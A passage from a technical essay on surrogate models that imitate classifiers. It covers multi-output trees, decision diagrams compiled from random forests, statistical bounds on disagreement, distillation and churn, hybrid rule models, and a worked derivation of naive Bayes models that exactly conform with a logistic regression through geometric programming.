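The surrogates contradict each other numerically only because they are approximate. If each one reproduced its class's probability exactly, the three outputs would add up to 1, because the classifier's probabilities do. Likewise, if three yes-or-no surrogates exactly reproduced whether the classifier picks A, B or C, exactly one of them would return "yes" for any input. Exact surrogates can still use different features, so a reader may struggle to combine them.

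Sokol and Flach's alternative is a single regression tree with several outputs. Each leaf stores a probability for every class being explained, so one path through the tree covers all of them. The method measures the gap between tree and classifier as half the sum of squared differences over the classes, averaged over altered versions of the input and weighted by closeness, as in LIME. Halving the sum keeps the measure between 0 and 1, because the squared differences between two lists of probabilities add up to at most 2, as they do for (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). For the clinic's two lists, the measure is (0.10² + 0.05² + 0.05²)/2 = 0.0075. The algorithm adds splits until the gap falls below a level the user chooses.

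*LIMETREE* warns that the probabilities in a leaf may sum to more than 1 and suggests rescaling them. Ordinary averages can't exceed 1 in total, because the average of lists that each sum to 1 also sums to 1, and leaving out classes can't increase the total. This is an advantage over separately fitted trees, whose probabilities can sum to more than 1 because the trees average over different groups of inputs.

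The method can reach full fidelity under certain conditions. For an image, it divides the picture into patches and considers every combination of visible and covered patches. Eight patches, for example, give 2⁸ = 256 altered images. A tree with one leaf for each altered image could match the classifier's probabilities exactly by storing them. However, a tree with 256 leaves would be hard to read, and the match would extend only to partly covered versions of one picture.

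### What a decision diagram keeps of a forest's vote

Gossen and Steffen show what each level of agreement requires for a random forest. They convert the forest into a decision diagram, which is like a decision tree except that branches can rejoin, so a part that several branches share appears only once. Their running example is a forest of three trees that assigns iris flowers to one of three species. They build several diagrams from it, each discarding more information than the last.

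| What the diagram keeps | Example of a final entry | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Every tree's vote | setosa, virginica, virginica | 108 |
| Number of votes for each species | setosa 1, virginica 2 | 79 |
| Majority label | virginica | 64 |
| Majority label, with redundant tests removed | virginica | 50 |
| Whether the label is setosa | no | 15 |

A test is redundant if earlier answers on the path already determine its result. For example, a petal known to be shorter than 3 cm must also be shorter than 5 cm. Removing redundant tests accounts for the drop from 64 to 50 nodes. The other reductions come from lowering the standard of agreement.

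The diagram of vote counts can reproduce a forest's probabilities as well as its labels. Many forests report each class's share of the votes as its probability, and the counts give those shares exactly. In other forests, each tree returns a probability for every class, and the forest averages them across trees. Gossen and Steffen write that their method could handle these forests too, but they expect the number of distinct final entries to grow very large and think approximation would probably be necessary.

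The 15-node diagram is an exact surrogate for one class against the rest. Gossen and Steffen report that the diagrams for all three species have fewer than 50 nodes in total, so here the three separate surrogates together are smaller than the single one they replace. Because they are exact, they can't contradict each other. Someone who only wants to know when the forest predicts "setosa" can read 15 nodes and ignore the tests that separate the other two species.

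Even if only the final label matters, the construction has to keep the vote counts until it has processed the last tree. Suppose one group of trees favours A and another favours B. If the votes are 2–1 for A and 3–0 for B, B wins overall by 4 to 2. If they are 3–0 for A and 2–1 for B, A wins by 4 to 2. The two groups' majority labels are the same in both cases, so finding the overall winner requires adding the vote counts.

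The intermediate diagrams may be far larger than the final one. In experiments with bigger iris forests, the diagrams that kept votes or vote counts soon became unmanageably large unless Gossen and Steffen removed redundant tests during construction. Removing those tests prevented the rapid growth in all three kinds of diagram. The majority-label diagram then had 722 nodes for 100 trees, 1,458 for 1,000 trees and 1,267 for 10,000 trees, while the forest grew from 1,312 nodes to 135,952. Whether people can read the final diagram depends on the data. For forests of 10,000 trees, it had 11 nodes on a small dataset about contact lenses and 3,760 on one about breast cancer.

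A method that only has to match the label can also stop early. In *An Efficient Compilation-Based Approach to Explaining Random Forests Through Decision Trees*, Murtovi, Schlüter and Steffen attach each tree of a forest to the leaves of the previous one and keep a running count of votes. When the leading class has more votes than any other class could still reach, they write its label into a leaf and skip the remaining trees. With 100 trees and two classes, this can happen after 51 votes. But a leaf written at 51–0 could correspond to a final vote of 51–49 or 100–0, so the finished tree no longer shows how confident the forest was, and anyone who may need the probabilities later has to request them before the conversion.

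### Which inputs must agree

Agreement on every possible input implies the same level of agreement on a plausible region or a finite sample, but not the reverse.

"Every possible input" includes impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old applicant with 30 years in the same job. A surrogate may need many extra branches to match the classifier on applicants who can't exist. Restricting the domain to a plausible region avoids this, but someone has to decide what counts as plausible, preferably with a measured guarantee of how many future inputs will fall inside the region. Defining agreement on a finite sample avoids that decision, but doesn't guarantee that the surrogate matches the classifier on any other input.

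The size of the region where a surrogate has to imitate the classifier affects what the surrogate appears to show. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, call this size "coverage". In one experiment, they trained a neural network on artificial data with two features, then fitted logistic regressions to its labels inside circles of different sizes around a single point. The weight on the first feature was positive in the widest circle and negative in the narrower ones, so a reader could draw opposite conclusions about that feature depending on the radius.

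They treated the network's labels as the truth and measured fidelity as two rates: the share of the network's positives that the surrogate also labelled positive, and the share of its negatives that the surrogate also labelled negative. This is useful when one label is rare, because a surrogate that gives every case the common label scores zero on one of the rates, even if its overall fidelity is high.

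With a finite dataset, a computer can compare the two models on every record. It can also compare them on every possible input if there are few enough. For example, 20 yes-or-no features allow about a million combinations. For larger domains, the choice is between testing random inputs and proving that the models agree.

Random tests can establish that disagreement is rare. If the two models disagree on a share p of inputs, the chance that n independent random inputs reveal no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 3,000, this chance is 5% when p is about 0.1%, so a test of 3,000 random inputs that finds no disagreement shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, the 95% bound after such a result is roughly 3/n, which never reaches zero, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million inputs.

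A lender with 100,000 applications a year could pass the 3,000-input test and still have about 100 decisions change each year. The bound also does not identify who is affected. If the models disagree on every member of a group that makes up 0.05% of applicants, there is a 22% chance that a sample of 3,000 includes nobody from that group and the test misses those disagreements.

The calculation also assumes that the tester draws the inputs independently and doesn't reuse inputs from fitting the surrogate. Most importantly, the bound applies only to the distribution the inputs came from. A test on last year's applicants gives no bound for next year's if the applicants change. For the questionnaire with 30 yes-or-no questions, a test on random answer sheets would bound disagreement only for random sheets, and a bound of 0.1% would still allow disagreement on more than a million possible sheets.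 Real people's answers follow patterns, so most of them could be among that million.

For probability agreement, the tester counts an input as a disagreement if any class's probability differs by more than the chosen tolerance. The result then bounds how often differences exceed the tolerance, but not how large those differences can be.

Random tests almost never detect some disagreements. Suppose a classifier approves incomes of €30,000 or more, and the surrogate approves only incomes above €30,000. The two disagree only at exactly €30,000. If the tester draws incomes at random to many decimal places, almost none will be exactly that amount, but real applicants often report round numbers.

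When the form of both models is known, comparing them on a few inputs can prove that they agree on every input. Suppose the classifier for the 30-question survey is a logistic regression. Its log-odds are a constant plus a weight for each question answered "yes", and Khosravi and colleagues show that a naive Bayes model with yes-or-no features has the same form. If the two models give equal probabilities on the sheet with no "yes" answers and on the 30 sheets with exactly one, their constants and weights are equal, so they agree on all 1.07 billion possible sheets. Comparing only the labels on those 31 sheets would prove very little, because many different weights produce the same labels.

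Forests and neural networks don't have such a simple form. One way to prove that a surrogate agrees with them is to build it through steps that each provably leave the function unchanged, as Gossen and Steffen do. Another is to have a solver search the whole domain and show that it contains no counterexample. Vidal and Ferry note that many related tasks, including robustness checks, are NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast in every case, but that modern solvers routinely handle large instances.

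## Training a surrogate to agree approximately, or only on known cases

Most people who train a surrogate don't attempt to prove agreement. They treat disagreement as a cost and look for a readable model that keeps it low. Vidal and Ferry write the general problem as

minimise L(g, h) + λ × R(g)

where h is the classifier, g is a candidate surrogate, L measures their disagreement and R measures the surrogate's complexity, such as its number of leaves. The weight λ sets the price of complexity. Disagreement is a penalty here, which makes a candidate less attractive but never rules it out. A constraint does rule candidates out: minimise R(g) subject to L(g, h) ≤ ε. Setting the cap ε to zero requires exact agreement on whichever inputs L counts.

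### Penalties and caps

Suppose a lender has records of 100 applicants. The classifier refuses everyone without a job. It also refuses the three employed applicants who have both a past default and high debts, but approves the many employed applicants with only one of those problems. A tree that tests only employment has two leaves and disagrees with the classifier on 3% of the records. A tree that also tests past defaults and debts has four leaves and agrees on all of them.

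If L is the share of disagreements, the small tree scores 0.03 + 2λ and the large one scores 4λ. When λ is 0.02, the scores are 0.07 and 0.08, so the small tree is selected even though it gives three people the wrong label. The large tree, which matches the classifier exactly, has the lower score only if λ is below 0.015. Capping L at zero selects the large tree without any tuning.

The rarer the disagreements, the smaller λ must be to remove them. If the same three people were among 1,000 applicants, λ would have to be below 0.0015. If the models differ only on inputs with zero probability, such as an income of exactly €30,000 in a continuous distribution, no positive λ makes the extra leaves worthwhile.

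Lowering λ also doesn't help if the surrogate is too small to match the classifier. If the lender allows only two leaves, the penalty method returns the employment tree whatever the weight, without indicating that the three disagreements were unavoidable. If the lender instead caps disagreements at zero, the problem has no solution, and an exhaustive solver can report this. The lender then knows that it must allow a larger tree or accept some disagreement.

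A cap on disagreement can select surrogates that no penalty weight λ would. Suppose the candidates are a two-leaf tree with 10% disagreement, a five-leaf tree with 6%, and an eight-leaf tree with none. The five-leaf tree beats the two-leaf tree only if λ is below about 0.013, and it beats the eight-leaf tree only if λ is above 0.02, so no weight selects it. A user can still get it by asking for the smallest tree with at most 6% disagreement.

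Poyiadzi and colleagues add coverage, the size of the region to imitate, as a third quantity that a user can fix or trade off. In one of their illustrations, a tree with seven leaves agreed with a black box on 92% of a grid spanning the data. A smaller tree could agree as often over a smaller region. Vidal and Ferry point out that solvers that find optimal trees and rule lists can also produce surrogates if the user replaces the true labels with the classifier's outputs. The resulting surrogate is the best available trade-off, but it may still disagree with the classifier on some inputs.

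### Distillation as a limit on changed predictions

In distillation, a student model trains on a teacher's probabilities, often mixed with the true labels. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) showed that this is closely related to training under a cap on churn, the predictions that change when a company retrains a model on new data. Companies may want to limit churn because it is expensive to test, since people may have to judge each case on which the old and new models disagree.

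Their problem is to minimise the new model's expected loss on the true labels, subject to an average divergence of at most ε from the old model. If the new model can take any form, the best solution is a mixture:

new probabilities = w × true probabilities + (1 − w) × old model's probabilities

A tighter cap means a smaller w. Distillation with the same mixture of true labels and old probabilities has the same best solution as training under the cap, so choosing w sets the cap. In practice, Jiang and colleagues try several values of w and keep the most accurate model that meets the cap.

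The cap applies to average divergence, which is easier to optimise than the share of changed labels. A model can therefore stay under the cap and still change some labels.

The theorem for finite samples also assumes that the set of candidate models is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members, and that it includes the old model. A set of small trees used to imitate a forest usually fails both conditions, because averaging two small trees generally produces a larger one and the forest isn't a small tree. Even when the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that divergence is at most ε plus a sampling error, so capping divergence at zero on the training data doesn't guarantee zero divergence elsewhere.

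In the experiments, the old model trained on 1,000 examples and the new one on 2,000. The table gives the share of test cases whose predicted label changed, averaged over 100 runs. For distillation, it shows the result for the setting with the fewest changes among those at least as accurate as retraining from scratch.

| Dataset | Retraining from scratch | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 18.2% | 9.0% |
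| Letters | 23.0% | 16.9% |
| EEG | 48.0% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 images | 52.0% | 29.1% |

Distillation clearly reduced churn, but these figures don't measure how well a student can copy a teacher, because the new models also had to learn from additional data. Keeping the old model would have reduced churn to zero.

### Students that could match their teachers but don't

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues tested copying more directly in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021). In their main experiments, the students trained only on the teacher's outputs. In several of these experiments, the student and teacher were neural networks of identical design, so the student could have copied the teacher exactly by arriving at the same weights.

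This worked for a small network that recognised handwritten digits. Given enough examples, the student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. It didn't work for ResNet-56, a much larger network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Agreement stayed below 80% even after the researchers added 50,000 artificial images to the training data. When the teacher was an ensemble of five such networks, the best of the many ways they tried of altering the training images gave 86% agreement.

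Even these figures overstate how much the students copied, because accurate models agree on many cases anyway. Two models with accuracies of 95% and 75% must agree on at least 70% of cases, even if they are unrelated. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained other students to imitate a different teacher and compared them with the original teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

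One possible cause was that the training images didn't provide enough information about the teacher. Training students on images the teacher had never seen helped slightly, but the best agreement was still only about 85%. The larger problem was that students often failed to match the teacher even on the images they were trained on. With a smaller network, ResNet-20, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83.3% after 5,000.

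The researchers then started the student's training from a blend of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up 25% of the blend or less, training settled on a poor solution. At 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%. Training could reach a matching solution when it started nearby, but not when it started from random weights, as it normally does.

More varied training images made it harder to get the student to match its teacher on those images. With the most heavily altered images, a student of the same design as its teacher matched it on only 60% of the training data, though such variety improved agreement on test images. Anyone who distils a network therefore has to balance showing the student enough of the teacher's behaviour against making the problem too hard for the training procedure to solve.

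### What later work adds

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained over 4,000 models on images, audio and text. Their main control had the teacher's design and starting weights but trained on the true labels, in a different order, without seeing the teacher's outputs. On TinyImageNet, a photograph dataset, the distilled students disagreed with the teacher on 15.1% of test images and the controls on 15.3%, so distillation barely improved agreement with the teacher's labels.

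The gap was much wider when the teacher had trained on randomly altered images, with 13.6% for the students and 19.6% for the controls. This is probably because the first teacher classified 99.98% of its training images correctly, so its outputs on them added little to the true labels. The second teacher made more mistakes in training, which gave its students more to copy. These students' training still gave the true labels a tenth of the weight, which made this a slightly less pure test of imitation than Stanton and colleagues' experiments.

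Most of the extra agreement came on images the teacher got wrong. Agreement on those images rose by about 12 percentage points over the best control, far more than on images the teacher got right. Mason-Williams and colleagues consider this a safety concern because students inherit their teacher's errors. For a surrogate it is desirable, because a surrogate is supposed to reproduce the classifier's errors, and any accurate model will already agree with the classifier on many of the cases the classifier gets right.

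In the experiment with altered images, some students learned from a fake teacher that gave every class the same probability. The best of these reached 65.7% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for the best students of the real teacher. A rise in accuracy after distillation is therefore not evidence that the student has copied anything from the teacher.

A teacher's outputs can still be very informative. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) gave students only a tenth of the teacher's training data from CIFAR-100. Students reached about 35% accuracy when trained on the true labels and about 61% when trained on the teacher's outputs. Softening the true labels, by giving the other classes equal small probabilities, added less than half a percentage point. The two studies are compatible because Mason-Williams and colleagues' students saw the same training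 data as their teachers and so had less to gain from the teachers' outputs.

In some settings, how closely a student matches its teacher depends on the student's size. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studies classifiers for jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions in physics experiments. Distillation reduced the divergence from the teacher for all 30 pairs of teacher and student, by more than half on average, but the reduction was smallest for the networks with the fewest layers. In *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026), by contrast, the share of matching labels was about the same for every pair of image classifiers, even though some students gained more accuracy than others.

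For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with its teacher. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that retaining the teacher's score isn't enough to show that distillation succeeded. Someone who needs a surrogate has even more reason to measure its agreement with the original classifier directly.

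### Matching every recorded case

Neural networks may fail to match a teacher even on their training data, but a decision tree can always match it there if allowed to grow large enough. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) give a short proof in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*. The tree splits m distinct records until each has its own leaf, and each leaf predicts the classifier's label for its record. This takes at most m − 1 tests, and usually fewer, because records with the same label can often share a leaf.

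A tree can match the classifier's label on every record in a dataset as long as identical records have identical labels. This is always true if the classifier has no random element and the records include every feature it uses. If a lender's classifier uses postcodes but the surrogate's dataset leaves them out, two applicants may have identical records but different labels, and no tree can match both labels.

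A surrogate that matches a classifier on every record in a dataset can still be wrong on every other input, because the records don't constrain the classifier's labels on those inputs. Amgoud and colleagues use a classifier with two yes-or-no features that returns 1 when the features differ and 0 when they are the same. Suppose the dataset contains only the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1), with labels 0 and 1. A tree that returns the second feature matches both records but is wrong on the other two inputs, (1, 0) and (1, 1).

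The same limitation applies to individual rules. To explain credit-risk models, Rudin and Yaron Shaposhnik developed rules that must hold for every recorded case. For example, a rule might be that everyone with two missed payments and high debts was refused. The rule accurately describes past decisions, but the next applicant could be a counterexample.

Rules of this kind are attractive partly because they are quick to check, taking time proportional to m × n for m records and n features. Checking a rule on every possible input is co-NP-complete for classifiers in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

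Rules that hold for every record in a dataset can also contradict each other. Amgoud and colleagues give an example with 101 zoo animals, described by 16 features and divided into seven classes. In the dataset, every animal that gives milk is a mammal, so "gives milk" explains why the antelope is a mammal. Every animal with feathers is a bird, so "has feathers" explains why the crow is a bird. But an animal that gave milk and had feathers would satisfy both rules, and it can't be both a mammal and a bird.

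They prove that no method that selects its explanations from the features of each recorded case can always provide an explanation, leave out every condition that the dataset doesn't require, and avoid such contradictions. They suggest allowing conditions that the dataset doesn't require. One option is to use only rules that conflict with no other rule that holds in the dataset, but the antelope's explanation then needs 14 of the 16 features.

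Their "surrogate explainer" produces shorter explanations. It grows a tree that matches every record, then derives explanations that hold for that tree on every possible input. In the zoo example, the tree first tests whether the animal gives milk. The antelope's explanation is still "gives milk", but the crow's becomes "gives no milk and has feathers", so no animal can satisfy both.

These explanations are consistent because they all describe the same tree. They don't show how the original classifier would label a feathered animal that gives milk. Many other trees would match the same records, and adding a record may require a different tree. A lender using this method could therefore give an applicant different explanations in January and February, even though its classifier hadn't changed.

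### Hybrid models

Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, build hybrids in which a set of rules or a linear model handles some cases and a black box handles the rest. They call the share of cases that the rules or linear model handles the hybrid's "transparency". They present the rules or linear model as a substitute for the black box on those cases, rather than an explanation of it.

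Most of these hybrids aim to preserve accuracy. Wang's training method minimises

share of errors + θ₁ × number of rules − θ₂ × transparency

where the weights θ₁ and θ₂ set the importance of short rule sets and wide coverage. An error is a mismatch with the true outcome, so the formula doesn't penalise a rule for contradicting the black box.

A hybrid can therefore change many of the black box's decisions without losing accuracy. If its rules cover 60% of cases, and the rules and the black box are each right on 80% of those cases, up to 24% of all decisions could change.

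Replacing the true outcomes in Wang's formula with the classifier's predictions changes the goal to preserving those predictions. Cases sent to the classifier then add no errors, because the hybrid returns the classifier's own prediction, so the only errors are cases where a rule contradicts the classifier. Requiring zero errors makes the hybrid match the classifier on every recorded case. Extending this to new inputs requires proof that each rule agrees with the classifier on every input the rule covers.

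Vidal and Ferry's survey describes two other approaches. Pan and colleagues (2020) search for rule lists that give a good trade-off between accuracy and transparency. Ferry and colleagues (2024) find a rule list that provably optimizes the training objective, but this doesn't imply that it agrees with the black box. One of their two methods builds the readable part first and then trains a black box specifically for the remaining cases, so it doesn't start with an existing classifier whose outputs it could preserve.

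An exact hybrid always exists, because a hybrid can send every case to the classifier. The question is how many cases the rules can decide without changing a prediction. For the lender with 100 applicants, no two-leaf tree could match the classifier on all the records. But a hybrid that uses a single rule to refuse applicants without a job, and sends the rest to the classifier, matches it on all 100.

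## Fitting a naive Bayes model that reproduces a logistic regression

When a surrogate and a classifier both have a simple mathematical form, the conditions for agreement can be written as equations between their parameters. A surrogate that satisfies these equations agrees with the classifier on every possible input, so there is no need to compare the two on any records. Khosravi and colleagues took this approach with a naive Bayes surrogate and a logistic regression. They define conformance as P(c | x) = F(x) for every input x, where P is the surrogate's joint distribution, F is the classifier and c is the positive class.

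A logistic regression is already fairly readable, because each feature has one weight whose sign shows whether the feature raises or lowers the probability. A naive Bayes model has about twice as many numbers and isn't easier to read, but it adds a distribution over the inputs. For each completed application form, a lender's conforming naive Bayes model gives the same probability of repayment as the logistic regression, and also the probability of the form itself.

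### From naive Bayes to logistic regression

Suppose there are n features, each equal to 0 or 1. The naive Bayes model stores three kinds of number, all strictly between 0 and 1:

- p, the probability of the positive class
- aᵢ, the probability that feature i equals 1 within the positive class
- bᵢ, the probability that feature i equals 1 within the negative class

By Bayes' rule, the odds of the positive class for a given input are p/(1 − p) times the ratio of the input's probability in the positive class to its probability in the negative class. Naive Bayes treats the features as independent within each class, so this ratio is a product with one term per feature. The term for feature i is aᵢ/bᵢ if the feature equals 1 and (1 − aᵢ)/(1 − bᵢ) if it equals 0.

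Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For the input whose features are all 0, the log-odds are

w₀ = ln(p/(1 − p)) + the sum over i of ln((1 − aᵢ)/(1 − bᵢ))

Changing feature i from 0 to 1 replaces ln((1 − aᵢ)/(1 − bᵢ)) with ln(aᵢ/bᵢ), which changes the log-odds by

wᵢ = ln(aᵢ/(1 − aᵢ)) − ln(bᵢ/(1 − bᵢ))

This change does not depend on the other features. The log-odds for any input are therefore w₀ plus the weights of the features that equal 1, which is the form of a logistic regression. No other logistic regression gives the same probabilities, because the all-zero input determines w₀ and the inputs with a single 1 determine the weights. This is Khosravi and colleagues' first lemma, that every naive Bayes distribution of this kind conforms with exactly one logistic regression.

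In the naive Bayes model, the weight wᵢ is the feature's log-odds in the positive class minus its log-odds in the negative class. A feature that is equally common in both classes has a weight of zero.

### From logistic regression back to naive Bayes

Someone who starts with the logistic regression knows the weights and has to find p and all the aᵢ and bᵢ. Each weight equation contains two unknowns, aᵢ and bᵢ, so one of them is a free choice. If the user picks any aᵢ between 0 and 1, the equation gives

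bᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(wᵢ) × (1 − aᵢ)/aᵢ)

The result is always between 0 and 1, however large or small the weight. With every aᵢ and bᵢ in place, the equation for w₀ gives p:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₀ − the sum over i of ln((1 − aᵢ)/(1 − bᵢ))

Any value on the right-hand side corresponds to a valid probability, so each choice of a₁ to aₙ gives exactly one conforming naive Bayes model (the second lemma).

Infinitely many naive Bayes models conform with the same logistic regression, because the naive Bayes model has 2n + 1 parameters and the logistic regression has only n + 1. Conformance imposes n + 1 equations, which leaves n parameters free to take any value between 0 and 1. For the questionnaire with 30 yes-or-no questions, the naive Bayes model has 61 parameters and the logistic regression has 31, so the user can choose 30.

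The user can't choose p freely, though. In any joint distribution, p is the average of P(c | x) over the inputs, so in a conforming model it must lie between the lowest and highest probabilities that the logistic regression returns. If a lender's classifier never gives an applicant more than a 75% chance of repaying, p can't be 90% in any conforming model, even if 90% of applicants actually repay.

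### Checking an example by hand

Khosravi and colleagues illustrate the lemmas with a two-feature logistic regression that has a constant of −1.16 and weights of 2.23 and −0.20. They give two naive Bayes models, P₁ and P₂, that conform with it.

| Parameter | P₁ | P₂ |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| a₁ | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| b₁ | 0.3 | 0.14 |
| a₂ | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| b₂ | 0.5 | 0.92 |

Putting the parameters of P₁ into the formulas gives

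w₁ = ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ 1.386 + 0.847 ≈ 2.23

w₂ = ln(0.45/0.55) − ln(0.5/0.5) ≈ −0.201 − 0 ≈ −0.20

w₀ = ln(0.5/0.5) + ln(0.2/0.7) + ln(0.55/0.5) ≈ 0 − 1.253 + 0.095 ≈ −1.16

The same calculation for P₂ gives −1.12, 2.22 and −0.25, which is close but not equal because the table's figures are rounded. Applying the inverse formulas to a₁ = 0.6, a₂ = 0.9 and the unrounded weights of P₁ gives b₁ = 9/65 ≈ 0.138, b₂ = 11/12 ≈ 0.917 and p = 22/61 ≈ 0.361. P₂ conforms exactly with these fractions, but rounding them to two decimals, as in the table, makes its class probabilities differ from the classifier's by up to 0.007. Anyone who publishes an exact surrogate therefore has to include enough digits.

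The next table uses the unrounded parameters. Both models give the same class probability, and the last two columns show how likely the input is under each model.

| x₁ | x₂ | Probability of the positive class | P₁(x) | P₂(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.255 | 0.276 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.295 | 0.029 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.220 | 0.635 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.230 | 0.060 |

For the input (1, 1), for example, P₁ gives the positive class 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.18 and the negative class 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.075. The total is 0.255, and 0.18/0.255 is about 0.71. (Khosravi and colleagues print 0.70 and 0.74 for the first two rows, which is what the rounded weights give.)

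P₁ and P₂ make the same predictions but assign very different probabilities to the inputs. The input (1, 0) is ten times as common under P₁ as under P₂, and the share of the positive class with feature 2 is 45% in P₁ and 90% in P₂. Neither percentage is a fact about the logistic regression, which determines only the difference of −0.20 between feature 2's log-odds in the two classes.

### Choosing among the conforming models

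More than one model can conform with the same classifier, so Khosravi and colleagues use data to choose among them. Their method, conformant learning, takes the models in a family that conform with the classifier and selects the one that gives the observed inputs the highest likelihood, which is the product of P(x) over the records. The true labels aren't used, because the classifier already determines the probability of each class for every input.

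If ten records consist of three (1, 1), three (1, 0), two (0, 1) and two (0, 0), they are about 1,450 times as likely under P₁ as under P₂, mainly because P₂ gives (1, 0) a low probability. If they instead consist of three (1, 1), six (0, 1) and one (0, 0), they are about 190 times as likely under P₂ as under P₁. The same classifier can therefore have different exact surrogates for two populations.

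Varando, Bielza and colleagues (2018) proposed a similar idea earlier, in *Markov Property in Generative Classifiers*. They suggested finding the maximum-likelihood joint distribution with a given "discrimination function", their term for the log-odds of the positive class.

A naive Bayes model trained in the usual way, by counting how often each feature equals 1 in each class, is simpler to fit but generally won't conform with a logistic regression trained on the same data. In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan explain the relationship between the two models by fitting one family of joint distributions in two ways. Maximising the joint likelihood of inputs and labels produces a generative classifier. Maximising the likelihood of the labels given the inputs, or minimising training errors directly, produces a discriminative one. They call the two a generative-discriminative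 pair, and naive Bayes and logistic regression are the standard example.

Ng and Jordan prove that, with unlimited data, the error rate of logistic regression is no higher than that of naive Bayes. But naive Bayes can get close to the error rate it would have with unlimited data using far fewer examples. Under certain conditions, the number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, whereas the number logistic regression needs grows in proportion to the number of features. Naive Bayes may therefore be more accurate on a small dataset and less accurate on a large one.

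A conforming model avoids this trade-off because its predictions on complete inputs are the same as the logistic regression's, whatever data the user fits it to. According to *Deriving discriminative classifiers from generative models* (2022), "generative" and "discriminative" describe how people construct a classifier, not the classifier itself. For instance, P₁ in the example is a joint distribution and the logistic regression isn't, but as classifiers they are the same function.

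In ordinary training, a false independence assumption distorts a naive Bayes model's class probabilities. In a conforming model, the constraints fix those probabilities to match the logistic regression's, so the assumption can distort only the model's distribution of inputs.

### Writing the search as a geometric program

A computer still has to find the best conforming model among infinitely many. Khosravi and colleagues turn the search into a geometric program, a type of optimisation problem that solvers handle quickly and reliably. Boyd, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *A tutorial on geometric programming*, define its parts as follows. All variables are positive. A monomial is a positive constant multiplied by variables raised to any powers, such as 2z√(x/y). A posynomial is a sum of monomials, such as 2x + 3y + 2z. The expression 2x + 3y − 2z isn't one, because of the minus sign. A geometric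 program has the form

minimise a posynomial, subject to (posynomial) ≤ 1 and (monomial) = 1

with as many constraints of each kind as the problem needs.

Because of these restrictions, when the solver replaces each variable with its logarithm, every monomial equation becomes linear and the whole problem becomes convex, so any solution that is best among its neighbours is best overall. Boyd and colleagues reported in 2007 that a standard solver could handle 1,000 variables and 10,000 constraints in under a minute on a small desktop computer. If no solution satisfies the constraints, the solver proves that none exists.

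Subtraction isn't allowed, so the program can't contain 1 − aᵢ. Each such quantity gets a variable of its own: a′ᵢ for the probability that feature i equals 0 in the positive class, b′ᵢ for the same probability in the negative class, and p′ for the probability of the negative class. The two formulas from the first lemma then become monomial equations:

e^(wᵢ) × (a′ᵢ × bᵢ)/(aᵢ × b′ᵢ) = 1, for each feature i

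e^(w₀) × (p′/p) × the product over i of (b′ᵢ/a′ᵢ) = 1

A naive Bayes model conforms with the logistic regression exactly when it satisfies all n + 1 of these conformance constraints. For P₁, the constraint on feature 1 is 9.33 × (0.2 × 0.3)/(0.8 × 0.7) = 1, and the constraint on the constant is 0.314 × (0.5/0.5) × (0.7/0.2) × (0.5/0.55) = 1, up to rounding.

#### Why the objective is a monomial

Maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising the product of 1/P(x) over the records. This product doesn't yet fit the required form, because P(x) is the sum of two monomials, one for each class, and the reciprocal of a sum is not a posynomial.

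The conformance constraints solve the problem. They fix the positive class's share of P(x) at F(x), a number that anyone can compute from the logistic regression before the fitting starts. Therefore

P(x) = P(x, c)/F(x)

and P(x, c) is a single monomial, p multiplied by one aᵢ or a′ᵢ for each feature. In the example, P₁ gives (1, 1) a probability of 0.18/0.706, which is 0.255 as before. The constants F(x) don't affect which model is best, so the solver can ignore them. What remains is a product of monomials, which is itself a monomial.

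Khosravi and colleagues reach the same result by expanding the dataset. They list each record once per class, with weights that add up to 1. Any such weights lead to the same best model, because the constraints already determine how the probability divides between the classes. The user can even treat every record as positive.

#### Why the sums can be inequalities

The variables also have to form valid probabilities, so p + p′ must equal 1, as must aᵢ + a′ᵢ and bᵢ + b′ᵢ for every feature. But each sum is a posynomial with two terms, and a geometric program allows only monomials in equations. Khosravi and colleagues therefore require each sum to be at most 1.

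Relaxing an equation like this could let the solver return probabilities that add up to 0.9 instead of 1. Khosravi and colleagues report that the sums always reached 1 in their experiments. Boyd and colleagues give a general test for when such a relaxation is harmless, but it requires a variable that appears in no monomial equation, and every variable here appears in at least one.

The sums must nevertheless equal 1 at the best solution. If aᵢ and a′ᵢ add up to 0.9, dividing both by 0.9 and multiplying p by 0.9 leaves every P(x, c) and the conformance constraints unchanged. But p + p′ is now less than 1. Multiplying p and p′ by the same number until they add up to 1 keeps the constraints satisfied and makes every record more probable, so the original solution wasn't the best. The same argument works for bᵢ and b′ᵢ, with p′ in place of p.

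For the 30-question survey, the full program has 122 variables, 31 equations and 61 inequalities, well within the size that Boyd and colleagues describe. More records don't make the program larger, because they only change the exponents in the objective.

#### What the fitted model learns about the inputs

Treating every record as positive also shows how little of the data the method uses. Suppose there are N records and feature i equals 1 in Nᵢ of them. The objective is then to minimise

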